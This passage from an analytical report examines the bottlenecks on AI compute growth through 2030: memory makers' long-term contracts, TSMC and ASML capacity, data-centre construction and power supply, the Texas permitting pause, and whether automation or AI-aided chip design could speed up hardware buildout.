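The slowest stage also affects how much other suppliers decide to build. SK hynix examines its customers' finances and the readiness of other key suppliers before it invests, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). TSMC sends its own staff to American data centres to check on construction and power. These checks make it less likely that a new factory will stand idle. But they can also make suppliers more cautious, since one that expects memory to grow 1.4x has little reason to double its own output.

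### What a few large companies can arrange

Chip packaging is the best evidence that concentration can help growth. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold over 2024 and 2025, faster than any peacetime heavy industry on record. It had a few large customers who all wanted the same product, and it did not have to wait for dozens of rivals to make the same investment.

Memory makers have few customers, which has helped them negotiate long contracts. High memory prices have repeatedly led to new factories and then to a glut. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a shift, at least for now, towards selling output in advance. SK hynix (2026) says its contracts typically run for five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. Samsung has five-year rolling agreements with large prepayments, according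 to *三星电话会* (董). *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Micron's customers must pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take it.

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output already committed | Over half of 2027–28 capacity | All HBM for 2027 | Over 75% of 2027 output |
| Long-term contracts | 14 customers | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 26 agreements |
| What customers put up | Deposits | Prepayments | $32 billion, mostly cash |
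| How long it expects the shortage to last | Through 2030 | Through 2028 | No end in sight |
| Source | SK hynix; 董 | 권; 董 | 鲍 |

Electrolyser developers lacked this kind of commitment from buyers, and many of their projects failed. The contracts also move some of the risk of overbuilding from the supplier to the customer, which is part of what the American government did for aircraft makers in the Second World War.

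Memory makers' long-term agreements commit customers to less than the headlines imply. Micron's agreements run as late as 2031 and include about $150 billion of sales not yet delivered. Micron expects revenue of about $61.5 billion next quarter, so that total equals a little over seven months of sales. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation. SK hynix also says customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply, which may overstate demand because customers can inflate their requests during a shortage to get a larger allocation.

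Large suppliers can also redirect capacity from phones and computers to AI. Samsung makes both memory and phones, and rising memory prices have hurt its phone business. Phone memory has been scarce since late 2025 because AI servers need so much memory, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*, reports that Samsung plans to prioritize HBM and server memory even though its mobile and networks businesses lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter. Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won, or about $80 billion, that quarter.

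AI companies can buy a larger share of the world's memory, but they have to outbid phone makers for it. Micron (2026) reported a gross margin of 90% in the unit that sells memory for phones and personal computers, compared with 83% in its cloud memory unit. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that a memory maker may earn less by switching a production line to HBM. Micron has agreed to much higher HBM prices for 2027, which will narrow the gap.

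### Why suppliers may build too little

Suppliers have good reasons to build less than their customers want. A shortage raises the price of what they already make. If they build too much, they are left with idle factories and falling prices, while a customer that cancels a project loses only what it has committed. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said "chipmakers would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

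The memory shortage has been very profitable for Micron. Its revenue in the quarter to early September was 4.8 times that of a year earlier, while the direct cost of what it sold (revenue minus gross profit) rose only 14%, from $6.1 billion to $7.0 billion. Output may have grown faster than costs, because each unit of memory usually becomes cheaper to make, but most of the increase in revenue clearly came from higher prices. The same was true at SK hynix, where DRAM shipments rose about 10% in the third quarter while average prices rose by more than 25%. Nvidia's extra revenue, by contrast, came mostly from selling more hardware.

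The memory makers have the money to build more, but they are giving much of it to shareholders. Samsung's chip division earned more in the third quarter alone than the 76.8 trillion won it plans to invest in all of 2026. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, and Samsung between 90 and 110 trillion. Micron expects to return all its excess cash over time.

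Memory makers are expanding. Samsung's chip investment is rising 62% in 2026 and will rise sharply again in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron invested $27.4 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next one and more in the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). That would bring its annual spending to more than 1.8 times the 2026 level. ASML expects its sales of equipment to memory makers to grow about 75% in 2026.

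Each of the three has a reason to expand, because a company that holds back can lose customers to the other two. The investment bank Nomura puts SK hynix's share of the HBM market at almost half, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). But the research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Samsung's recovery is hard to reconcile with the three quietly limiting output together.

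SK hynix is balancing these pressures by bringing forward construction of factory shells, but opening the clean rooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires. Waiting to install machines protects it against a glut, and having the shells ready saves time when customers commit to more. The company's M15X plant reaches full capacity at the end of 2026, and SK hynix expects DRAM shipments to jump by about 25% in the fourth quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Memory output can evidently rise fast for a short time once a factory is ready.

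Memory makers are now investing heavily, but the main problem is how long new capacity takes to build. Samsung says a new factory takes more than three years to start production, so its extra investment in 2027 can hardly add to output in 2028. Most of Micron's increase in spending goes to clean rooms that will be ready in late 2028 or later. The shortage of 2026 and 2027 reflects how little the companies had started to build before AI demand became so strong.

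### Is TSMC too cautious?

TSMC has no close rival in making AI processors, so customers would find its caution harder to avoid than Samsung's or Micron's. In October it kept its 2026 capex budget at $60–64 billion, even though its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the supply gap was still large. He could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

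The company could afford to spend more. In the third quarter it invested NT$443 billion (New Taiwan dollars), less than half of the NT$920 billion in cash its operations generated, and it held the equivalent of $126 billion in cash and securities. It says it based the size of the budget on its expectation of strong demand for several years, including from AI agents. It also says equipment is in short supply.

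Construction and machine deliveries seem to explain the pace of TSMC's spending better than its budget does. The company had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of its budgeted range, it must spend 1.4 times as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. A company that was rationing money would more likely be close to the top of it.

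TSMC was too cautious earlier, at least about its N3 process. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it has now had to plan four more factories for N3, which was already well established. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect TSMC's capital spending to rise to about $75 billion in 2027, 1.2 times the midpoint of the 2026 range, while the bank UBS expects $90 billion, or 1.45 times. Either would be a large increase for a manufacturer, but AI companies' spending on compute is growing much faster.

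Customers have a few alternatives to TSMC. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many projects for its 2-nanometre process in 2026 as in 2025. Intel offers a competing packaging method, EMIB, though Wei maintains that CoWoS is still customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). He also said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. These competitors give TSMC a reason to expand, but they can't replace its output within a few years.

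A less concentrated industry might have had more spare capacity in 2026, because some firms would probably have bet on AI earlier. But its firms would still have needed three years to build a memory factory, and they would have had to buy their EUV machines from ASML.

### The tightest stage to 2030, and what money could change

Memory looks like the tightest stage through 2028. Total DRAM supply will grow by only about a quarter in 2027, Samsung already has buyers for all its HBM that year, and designers are accepting shorter stacks to stretch the supply. In 2027, more money can ease the shortage mainly by moving DRAM from phones and computers to AI. That could still produce fast growth in HBM for a year or two, but it would raise prices for everyone else. Higher prices will reduce other demand, and Samsung already expects the smartphone market to shrink in 2027.

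New memory factories should add supply from late 2028, but how much depends on whether the memory makers fill them with machines. AI companies' money could matter most in that decision. The memory makers need to know that someone will buy the output in 2030 and pay for it even if AI demand falls; they don't need loans. Larger deposits and firm minimum purchases, agreed in 2026 or 2027, could add more memory by 2030 than another price rise would.

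The supply of EUV machines is likely to become the tightest limit on growth in 2029 and 2030, because TSMC and the memory makers will all want them for their new factories. Logic chipmakers such as TSMC provided 54% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and memory makers provided the other 46%. Some customers are already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030, which gives ASML time to expand for those years, but it has little time to affect 2028. If ASML raised output by 60% in 2028 instead of 30%, it would ship about 136 machines instead of 110. Using the same illustrative starting range as before, chipmakers would still end the year with only about 5% more machines in total than they otherwise would.

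If ASML kept expanding production by 30% a year after 2028, the number of EUV machines in use would grow only about 1.2x to 1.3x a year. Compute could grow faster only if AI took even more wafers and memory from other products, or if chips and machines improved.

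## Whether factory-made hardware escapes the limits of large construction

Once suppliers have made the chips, AI companies still have to house and power them. Optimists expect this to go faster than most large construction, with AI hardware spreading like electronics rather than power stations, because a data centre consists mainly of small, standard parts. Factories make chips, racks of servers and cooling units in long production runs, and crews can install thousands of them at the same time. With a crew for each hall, a company can fit out a hundred halls in about the time it takes to fit out one, whereas adding crews to a nuclear reactor doesn't speed up construction proportionally. The crews also get better with each hall, and the owner can use the first one before the rest are ready.

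The cost breakdown supports this view. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land account for the other $14 billion. About two thirds of the money is therefore spent on finished products from factories.

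### Small units and large units

The main research on this question concerns energy. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared technologies ranging from e-bikes and solar panels to nuclear plants in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*. They placed each technology on a scale from "granular" (small, cheap, repeatable units) to "lumpy" (large, expensive, indivisible ones), based on the cost or size of one unit. They then checked how position on that scale relates to each of nine other characteristics separately.

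Wilson and colleagues measured how fast a technology spread by counting the years it took to rise from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but unit cost explains only 22% of the variation. Costs also fell faster with experience for smaller units, and unit size explains 33% of the variation in how fast they fell. That figure stayed the same when they measured experience by the number of units built instead of total capacity, which removes the savings from building bigger units.

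Their evidence on cost overruns is the most relevant to data centres. Across 350 electricity projects, the risk of overruns tended to rise with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to fall with size for solar and wind farms. An AI data centre resembles a solar farm in being a very large project made of small units.

None of this shows that modular products can grow 2.5x a year. If a product's growth follows an S-shaped curve and starts at 2.5x a year, it goes from 1% to 50% of its market in about five years. One that takes 20 years to do the same starts at only about 1.26x a year. *Green hydrogen* (2022), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, lists smartphones and internet hosts among the historical cases of unusually fast growth, and describes both as highly modular and needing little coordination. Yet the curves Odenweller and colleagues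 fitted to both start at less than 2x a year, though these curves smooth out variation between individual years.

Wilson and colleagues point out that their comparison leaves out profitability, which earlier research had linked to faster adoption. AI's buyers expect unusually high returns, which is a reason to expect AI hardware to spread faster than the comparison suggests. But small units can still spread slowly if they depend on other changes. Cars are fairly small, yet they spread slowly because they needed new roads and changed how people lived. Engines and appliances last for years, while the infrastructure around them can last for decades or centuries. Nuno Bento, one of the researchers, told IIASA (2020), the institute where several of them worked, that smaller innovations "are not a panacea". AI chips, like solar panels and heat pumps, still need an electricity network.

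A small product can come from a very large factory. Wilson and colleagues cite research that attributes over a third of the fall in solar module costs between 2001 and 2012 to much larger factories. Chips also depend on large factories, which take years to build. Modularity therefore helps much more with installing chips than with expanding their supply.

### From empty land to a working site

The best-known example of fast installation is the first Colossus cluster in Memphis, which xAI completed in 122 days with about 100,000 chips. The 122 days do not include constructing the building, because xAI used a former appliance factory. By February 2025, the company had doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips. Colossus shows how fast a determined company can fill an existing building with standard equipment, but it is a poor guide to how long a new site takes.

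Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, is a better test because Amazon started with farmland. According to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, the land still grew corn and soybeans in early 2024, and the first seven buildings later drew about 525 megawatts, or 75 each. Amazon plans 23 more, which would bring the site to 2.2 gigawatts. Thirty buildings at 75 megawatts each would draw 2.25 gigawatts, so Amazon is in effect repeating the same building.

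Epoch AI's figures suggest that building a large data center would still take most of the time it does now even if crews could install standard equipment such as racks instantly. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows for interior work, racks and networking. The sites it was tracking in late 2025 took, or were planned to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt.

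Opening sites in phases has let the record for the largest site rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 200,000 at Colossus in February 2025, 470,000 at New Carlisle in December 2025 and 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. The doubling time of seven months is based on only ten such records. When Epoch ran 1,000 simulations that varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, around a central estimate of 3.3x.

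The trend has continued since then. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Extending the fitted line from August 2024 gives about 1.4 million for that date.

A pause is likely to follow, as Epoch expected in June 2026 that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several very large projects are due. The biggest of these, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. That is below the fitted trend of about 5 million for that date, though Epoch describes it as a return to the trend.

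### Sites due in 2026

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total facility power by July 2026. Facility power includes cooling and other overheads, while Epoch's latest list gives only IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence about a site. The table uses 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites, and shows the range from 1.2 to 1.4 for the other two. It gives compute in millions of H100-equivalents.

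| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | Facility power, late November 2026 | Compute projected in June 2026 | Compute running, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1.2 GW | 0.82 by June | 0.82 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1.5–1.7 GW | 1.1 by July | 1.48 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.8 GW | 0.74 by June | 0.77 |
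| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.8 GW | 1.0 by October | 0.77 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 1.0–1.2 GW | 1.0 by November | 1.02 |

By late November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed one gigawatt and Abilene had roughly reached it. Prometheus was still short six months after its expected date, and Fairwater Atlanta was still short eight months after its date. Colossus 2 can't have reached a gigawatt in February, when it was expected to, because in early April it had only about 560,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of its November total.

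The projections from June 2026 were somewhat more accurate, although those for New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta were made only days ahead. Colossus 2 and Abilene met their projections, while Prometheus fell about a quarter short. A sixth site, built by the developer QTS in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November. It was not among the five largest sites later that month, so it missed that date, perhaps by only a few weeks.

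These comparisons are rough. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Prometheus may already have passed a gigawatt. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 also rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts between two versions of its data in November, which more likely reflects new information than 300 megawatts of construction in a few weeks.

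Longer-range forecasts have slipped by similar amounts. In 2025 Epoch expected Microsoft to finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by September 2027, and it now expects the second quarter of 2028. If new capacity grows 2.5x a year and every project opens six months late, the amount added in a given period is 37% lower than planned, but that amount still grows 2.5x a year unless the delays keep getting longer.

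All these sites were already under construction when Epoch made its forecasts, and many announced projects never get that far. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned power. The institute, which advises data-centre operators, concludes that about 25% of the planned power will be in use. If its two assumptions are right, this estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the power used by sites that reach only part of their planned size.

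### Power lines, transformers and workers

The electricity supply is the hardest part to divide into small units. New Carlisle's planned 2.2 gigawatts nearly equals the peak demand of El Paso Electric, a utility with 465,000 customers. A site of that size needs high-voltage lines, a substation with large transformers to lower the voltage, and possibly new power plants.

Transformers and gas turbines are also made in factories, but the largest ones are not modular. They are expensive, built to order and needed in small numbers, so one late delivery can delay an entire building. New transmission lines take even longer, about a decade according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

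Building several sites at once also requires more skilled workers. Five sites need about five times as many electricians as one, and hiring them away from other projects delays those projects. Modular designs reduce on-site work by moving some wiring and assembly into factories, but crews still have to connect the equipment on site.

AI companies have a strong reason to pay to get power sooner. A gigawatt of servers contains about $30 billion of computing hardware, and its rental value normally falls by a quarter to a third each year. A company that has already bought the chips could lose $7.5 billion to $10 billion by waiting a year for electricity. It can avoid some of that loss by ordering the chips later, but its customers would still have to wait.

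### Generating power on site

A company can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own power plant. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* describes gas generation at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, with 400 megawatts at first and 700 later. The site's total facility power was about 800 megawatts in late 2026, so 400 megawatts could supply about half of it and 700 almost 90%. AEP Ohio, a utility in the same state, had paused new data-centre connections.

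On-site generation moves the bottleneck from the grid to the makers of generating equipment. According to the same article, the backlog of gas-turbine orders extends into the early 2030s, so a company that orders now would get little power from large turbines before 2030. It could instead use smaller turbines or piston engines, which fit the modularity argument better because a site can add them one at a time, although they usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity. Every gas plant also needs a fuel supply and permits.

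### The Texas pause

Permits became a serious obstacle in Texas, which has 15 of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's main grid, and large projects could not connect until it was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers had requested an estimated 474 GW of connections (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about sixteen times the power that all AI chips sold through 2025 would draw, so most of those requests can't be for AI data centres that anyone will soon build.

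The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, had already planned to sort through the requests. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT provisionally accepted into its first group for study 362 large projects with requests totaling 191.8 gigawatts, roughly double the state's record demand. ERCOT excluded another 373 projects with requests totaling more than 300 gigawatts.

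ERCOT had planned to check whether projects were ready to build, with land and permits in place, while it studied how much electricity each could have. The governor's order requires it to finish the checks before it starts the study. ERCOT also had to send 461 data centres a survey of about 130 questions, on subjects from water use to ownership.

On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). This probably also blocks the usual alternative to a grid connection, an on-site gas plant, because the plant needs an air permit. The audit asks developers whether they plan to generate their own electricity, as FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports, and Abbott wants future laws to encourage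 this.

ERCOT planned to present the final results in December 2026, so the pause on connections would last at least four months. The halt on permits has no fixed end date, and approvals after the audit will depend on the state agencies.

The pause did little visible damage to computing capacity in 2026. Abilene, in Texas, still reached about a million H100-equivalents by November, as Epoch had projected in June. The order mainly affects projects still waiting for a connection, and since large sites take one to several years to build, most of any lost capacity would have opened in 2027 or later. The audit might help serious developers if it removes speculative projects from the queue. However, the pause also exposes a weakness in the modularity argument. Spreading work across many crews and sites protects the industry from a late delivery at one of them, but not from a single political decision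 that holds up hundreds of projects at once.

When one site can't get enough power, companies can spread their chips across more sites. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving customers. Customers' requests can go to whichever data centre has room, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several sites. The power available at one site therefore doesn't limit the whole industry. Spreading the chips out makes power connections easier to find, but it doesn't reduce the total electricity that power companies have to generate.

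### More computing from each watt

Better chips do reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of computing. The growth factors multiply:

growth of compute = growth of power × growth of compute per watt

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the energy efficiency of the leading machines improved 1.34x a year. At that rate, compute growth of 2.5x a year requires power to grow about 1.87x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.34). Over five years, compute would increase almost 100-fold and power about 23-fold.

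The uncertainty in the efficiency trend changes this only a little. Its 90% confidence interval is 1.25x to 1.43x, which implies power growth of 1.75x to 2.0x. A separate estimate from the same research puts growth in the machines' power use at 2.0x a year, with an interval of 1.6x to 2.2x.

Nearly all the improvement in efficiency comes from new chips, which do more calculations with the same electricity. Better cooling and power conversion add less than 5% a year, and they can't add much more, because the most efficient data centres already use most of their electricity for computing. A data centre's efficiency therefore rises mostly in steps, when it gets a new generation of chips.

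The two Colossus sites provide a recent check on this rate. Epoch AI estimates that the first had about 200,000 H100-equivalents and 278 megawatts of IT power in February 2025, or roughly 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 had about 1,180 per megawatt in late November 2026. This is an improvement of about 1.32x a year, very close to the longer trend.

The choice of chip also affects how much computing a data center gets from its power. In late 2026, New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, had about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene, which uses Nvidia's, had about 1,240. The difference equals about a year and a half of average progress in efficiency. Companies short of power can therefore get more computing by buying more efficient chips, if suppliers have enough to sell.

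Efficiency gains help, but power supply still matters. Epoch has found that compute per watt improves 1.4x a year for leading AI chips. At that rate, if power for AI grew 1.5x a year, as solar capacity did in its best decade, compute would grow about 2x a year. To keep compute growing 2.5x a year, compute per watt would have to improve about 1.67x a year.

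## Whether AI could speed up the building of its own hardware before 2030

Fast-growing industries of the past, such as wartime shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing, had to recruit and train their workers, and data-centre builders now compete for a limited number of electricians. If AI and robots could do this work, factories could produce the workforce for more factories, and past growth rates would be a poor guide. This is the strongest reason to think that precedent may not hold, but it affects computing capacity by 2030 only if the change comes early enough to produce more chips and power before then.

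### How fast an economy can copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Suppose an economy has only two sectors, machine shops and steelworks, and nothing wears out. Each machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel, and each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. If 100 machines are split equally between the sectors, they make 50 new machines a year and use all the steel, so the economy grows 1.5x a year. No other split can sustain faster growth, because steel either runs short or goes partly unused.

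An economy with the wrong mix of machines grows more slowly at first. If 90 of the 100 machines are in steelworks and can't be moved, the other ten make only ten new machines in the first year, so the total grows 1.1x. If the new machines go to the machine shops, annual growth rises to about 1.2x, 1.3x and then 1.5x over the next three years.

If every machine needs a worker and the number of workers hardly grows, most new machines stand idle. The von Neumann rate therefore becomes relevant only when machines can replace the workers.

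### The calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate for the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables that show what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. For every sector, the calculation requires:

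output = inputs that all sectors use up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in place

The von Neumann rate is the highest g that satisfies all 398 equations at once. Binder first treated labour as free. He then added the cost of replacing workers with $30,000 robots and computing, using an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so he also tried costs ten times as high. The table converts his rates into growth factors per year.

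| Assumptions | Factories run as they do now | Run around the clock, with maintenance stops | Run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.84x | 2.34x | 3.97x |
| Robots and computing at the main cost estimate | 1.75x | 2.20x | 3.53x |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 1.39x | 1.58x | 1.99x |
| Main estimate, plus costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 1.57x | 1.80x | 2.59x |
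| The same, with part of output consumed | 1.26x | 1.38x | 1.77x |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. With delays and costlier resources included, it would grow 1.8x to 2.6x a year before any consumption. New AI compute already grows about 2.5x a year, so full automation would not necessarily make it grow faster. Automation would help the rest of the economy keep up, so AI would be less likely to run short of money, power or materials as it grows.

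AI hardware can grow faster than these rates for a while by taking a larger share of the economy. Binder also assumed that factories would keep using 2017 methods. With methods better suited to robots, such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, he roughly estimates growth of 2.7x to 7.4x a year.

The calculation is less informative about chips. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing version of the economy, so even a severe problem in chipmaking could be hard to see in the totals. When a reader suggested that leading-edge chips might be the bottleneck, Binder doubted it, but said he had not investigated in detail and that a broader sector might hide the problem.

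The American economy also has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models this shift with a simpler set of 71 sectors. In the model, machinery output doubles within months, but electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

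Doubling in four years means growing only 1.19x a year. Data centres could take a growing share of the electricity, as they do now, but even full automation would add little to total power supply in its first few years.

### From AI managers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, microscopic machines build things much faster, perhaps doubling in number within days or weeks.

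Forethought estimates that the number of robots could initially double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling worldwide took six years. One of Forethought's two methods uses the value American manufacturers add in a year, which is about half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, manufacturing could replace its own capital in roughly two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

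The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because new robots need new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would reduce design and management costs. The two methods agree partly because both rely on large, uncertain adjustments for AI's effect on productivity.

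The first stage could matter soonest because it needs no robots. Forethought thinks it could raise physical output about tenfold, by combining a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

The threefold gain looks much too high. It assumes that AI could raise the average firm to the level of the best, which Forethought puts at about three times the average. In Binder's data, American factories at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. He attributes only about a third of the variation between factories to things AI could improve, such as management and research, which implies a gain of little more than 10%. The two sources measure productivity differently, but a gap this large makes the tenfold estimate a weak basis for a forecast.

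### Replacing land, replacing labour

The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent for an economy escaping its main constraint. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) modelled centuries of British data on wages, land rents and capital. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, because fewer people then shared the same land. After 1750, population, wages and capital all grew quickly while land rents stayed almost flat, which suggests that production depended less on land than before. Coal is the likely reason, since a mine supplies far more energy than a forest of the same size.

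AI could reduce production's dependence on labour, as steam reduced its dependence on land. Two measures would show how far this change had gone: AI's share of the economy, and workers' share of costs across AI's supply chain, from chip design to electricity. Workers' share of national income has not fallen much in the 2020s. There seems to be no serious estimate of their share of costs in AI's supply chain, so it is unclear how close AI is to building its hardware without people.

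British wages grew more in the 60 years after about 1800 than in the 200 years before, but even that change is very slow for a forecast that ends in 2030.

Partial automation may also achieve much less than full automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth by 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated could not have made up for the slow tasks that remained.

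Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining ones. If people had to do only one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. This could ease a shortage of workers, provided they can learn the remaining jobs, but it wouldn't help a factory that is waiting for a lithography machine.

### AI in chip design

AI already helps design chips, where its effects on hardware are easiest to measure. OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, a chip for running finished AI models. Its engineers went from the first circuit code to a design ready for manufacturing in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, said this usually takes 18 months to two years. The project took just under 20 months from early architecture to the first chip, with an average team of fewer than 100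 people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026).

Ho's comparison is rough. His team avoided difficult features such as stacking chips in three dimensions, and Broadcom helped with the physical design. Ho also doubts that OpenAI will produce new chips back to back at this pace, because replacing a fleet for a 2% improvement isn't worthwhile.

AI has also made parts of chips smaller. OpenAI estimates that its models reduced the circuit area of one of Jalapeño's calculating units by 13% and of another by 10%. OpenAI also reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area in work on AMD's next flagship AI processor. But Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these gains apply to individual blocks of circuitry. If a block fills 40% of a chip, making it 10% smaller shrinks the whole chip by 4%, so each wafer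 yields about 4% more chips.

Faster progress in design would matter more than any single improvement. OpenAI says the AMD work achieved about a year of progress in under five months. If all progress in price-performance sped up that much, the long-run gain of 30% a year would rise to almost 90%. Such a large speedup is unlikely, because price-performance also depends on new manufacturing processes and on memory. But even if the gain rose only from 30% to 40% a year, the same spending would buy about a third more new capacity after four years.

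The growth trend in computing capacity already includes some help from AI. Google has used AI-designed layouts in three generations of its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Results in the same article suggest that gains get harder to find in well-studied designs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AI to improve the rules for which data a processor keeps in its fast memory. In two days they beat the best previous method by 5.3% on one set of tests, but on an older and more heavily studied set, a 0.9% gain took 18 days.

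Automating one step of a project can save a lot of work without shortening the whole project by as much. Nvidia used to need eight people for about ten months to adapt its library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process. AI now does it overnight on one chip, according to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*. But in Huy Đức's *AI có thể rút ngắn 10 tháng làm việc của kỹ sư*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says AI is still far from designing an entire processor.

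A finished chip design still needs wafers, memory and packaging. OpenAI expected only small deployments of its Jalapeño chip in late 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Better designs can raise the compute from each wafer before 2030, but they do much less to increase the number of wafers.

### AI on the construction site

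AI could also help builders plan deliveries, schedule crews and spot mistakes, but there seem to be no comparable measurements of the time this saves on data centres or chip factories. Builders still need many skilled people. Chmura, an economics consultancy, cites estimates that a data centre needs 0.7 to 2 construction workers per megawatt at peak, or 700 to 2,000 for a gigawatt, and that each building takes 18 to 36 months. A trade association estimates that the American construction industry needed to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that data-centre projects already pay a premium for labour.

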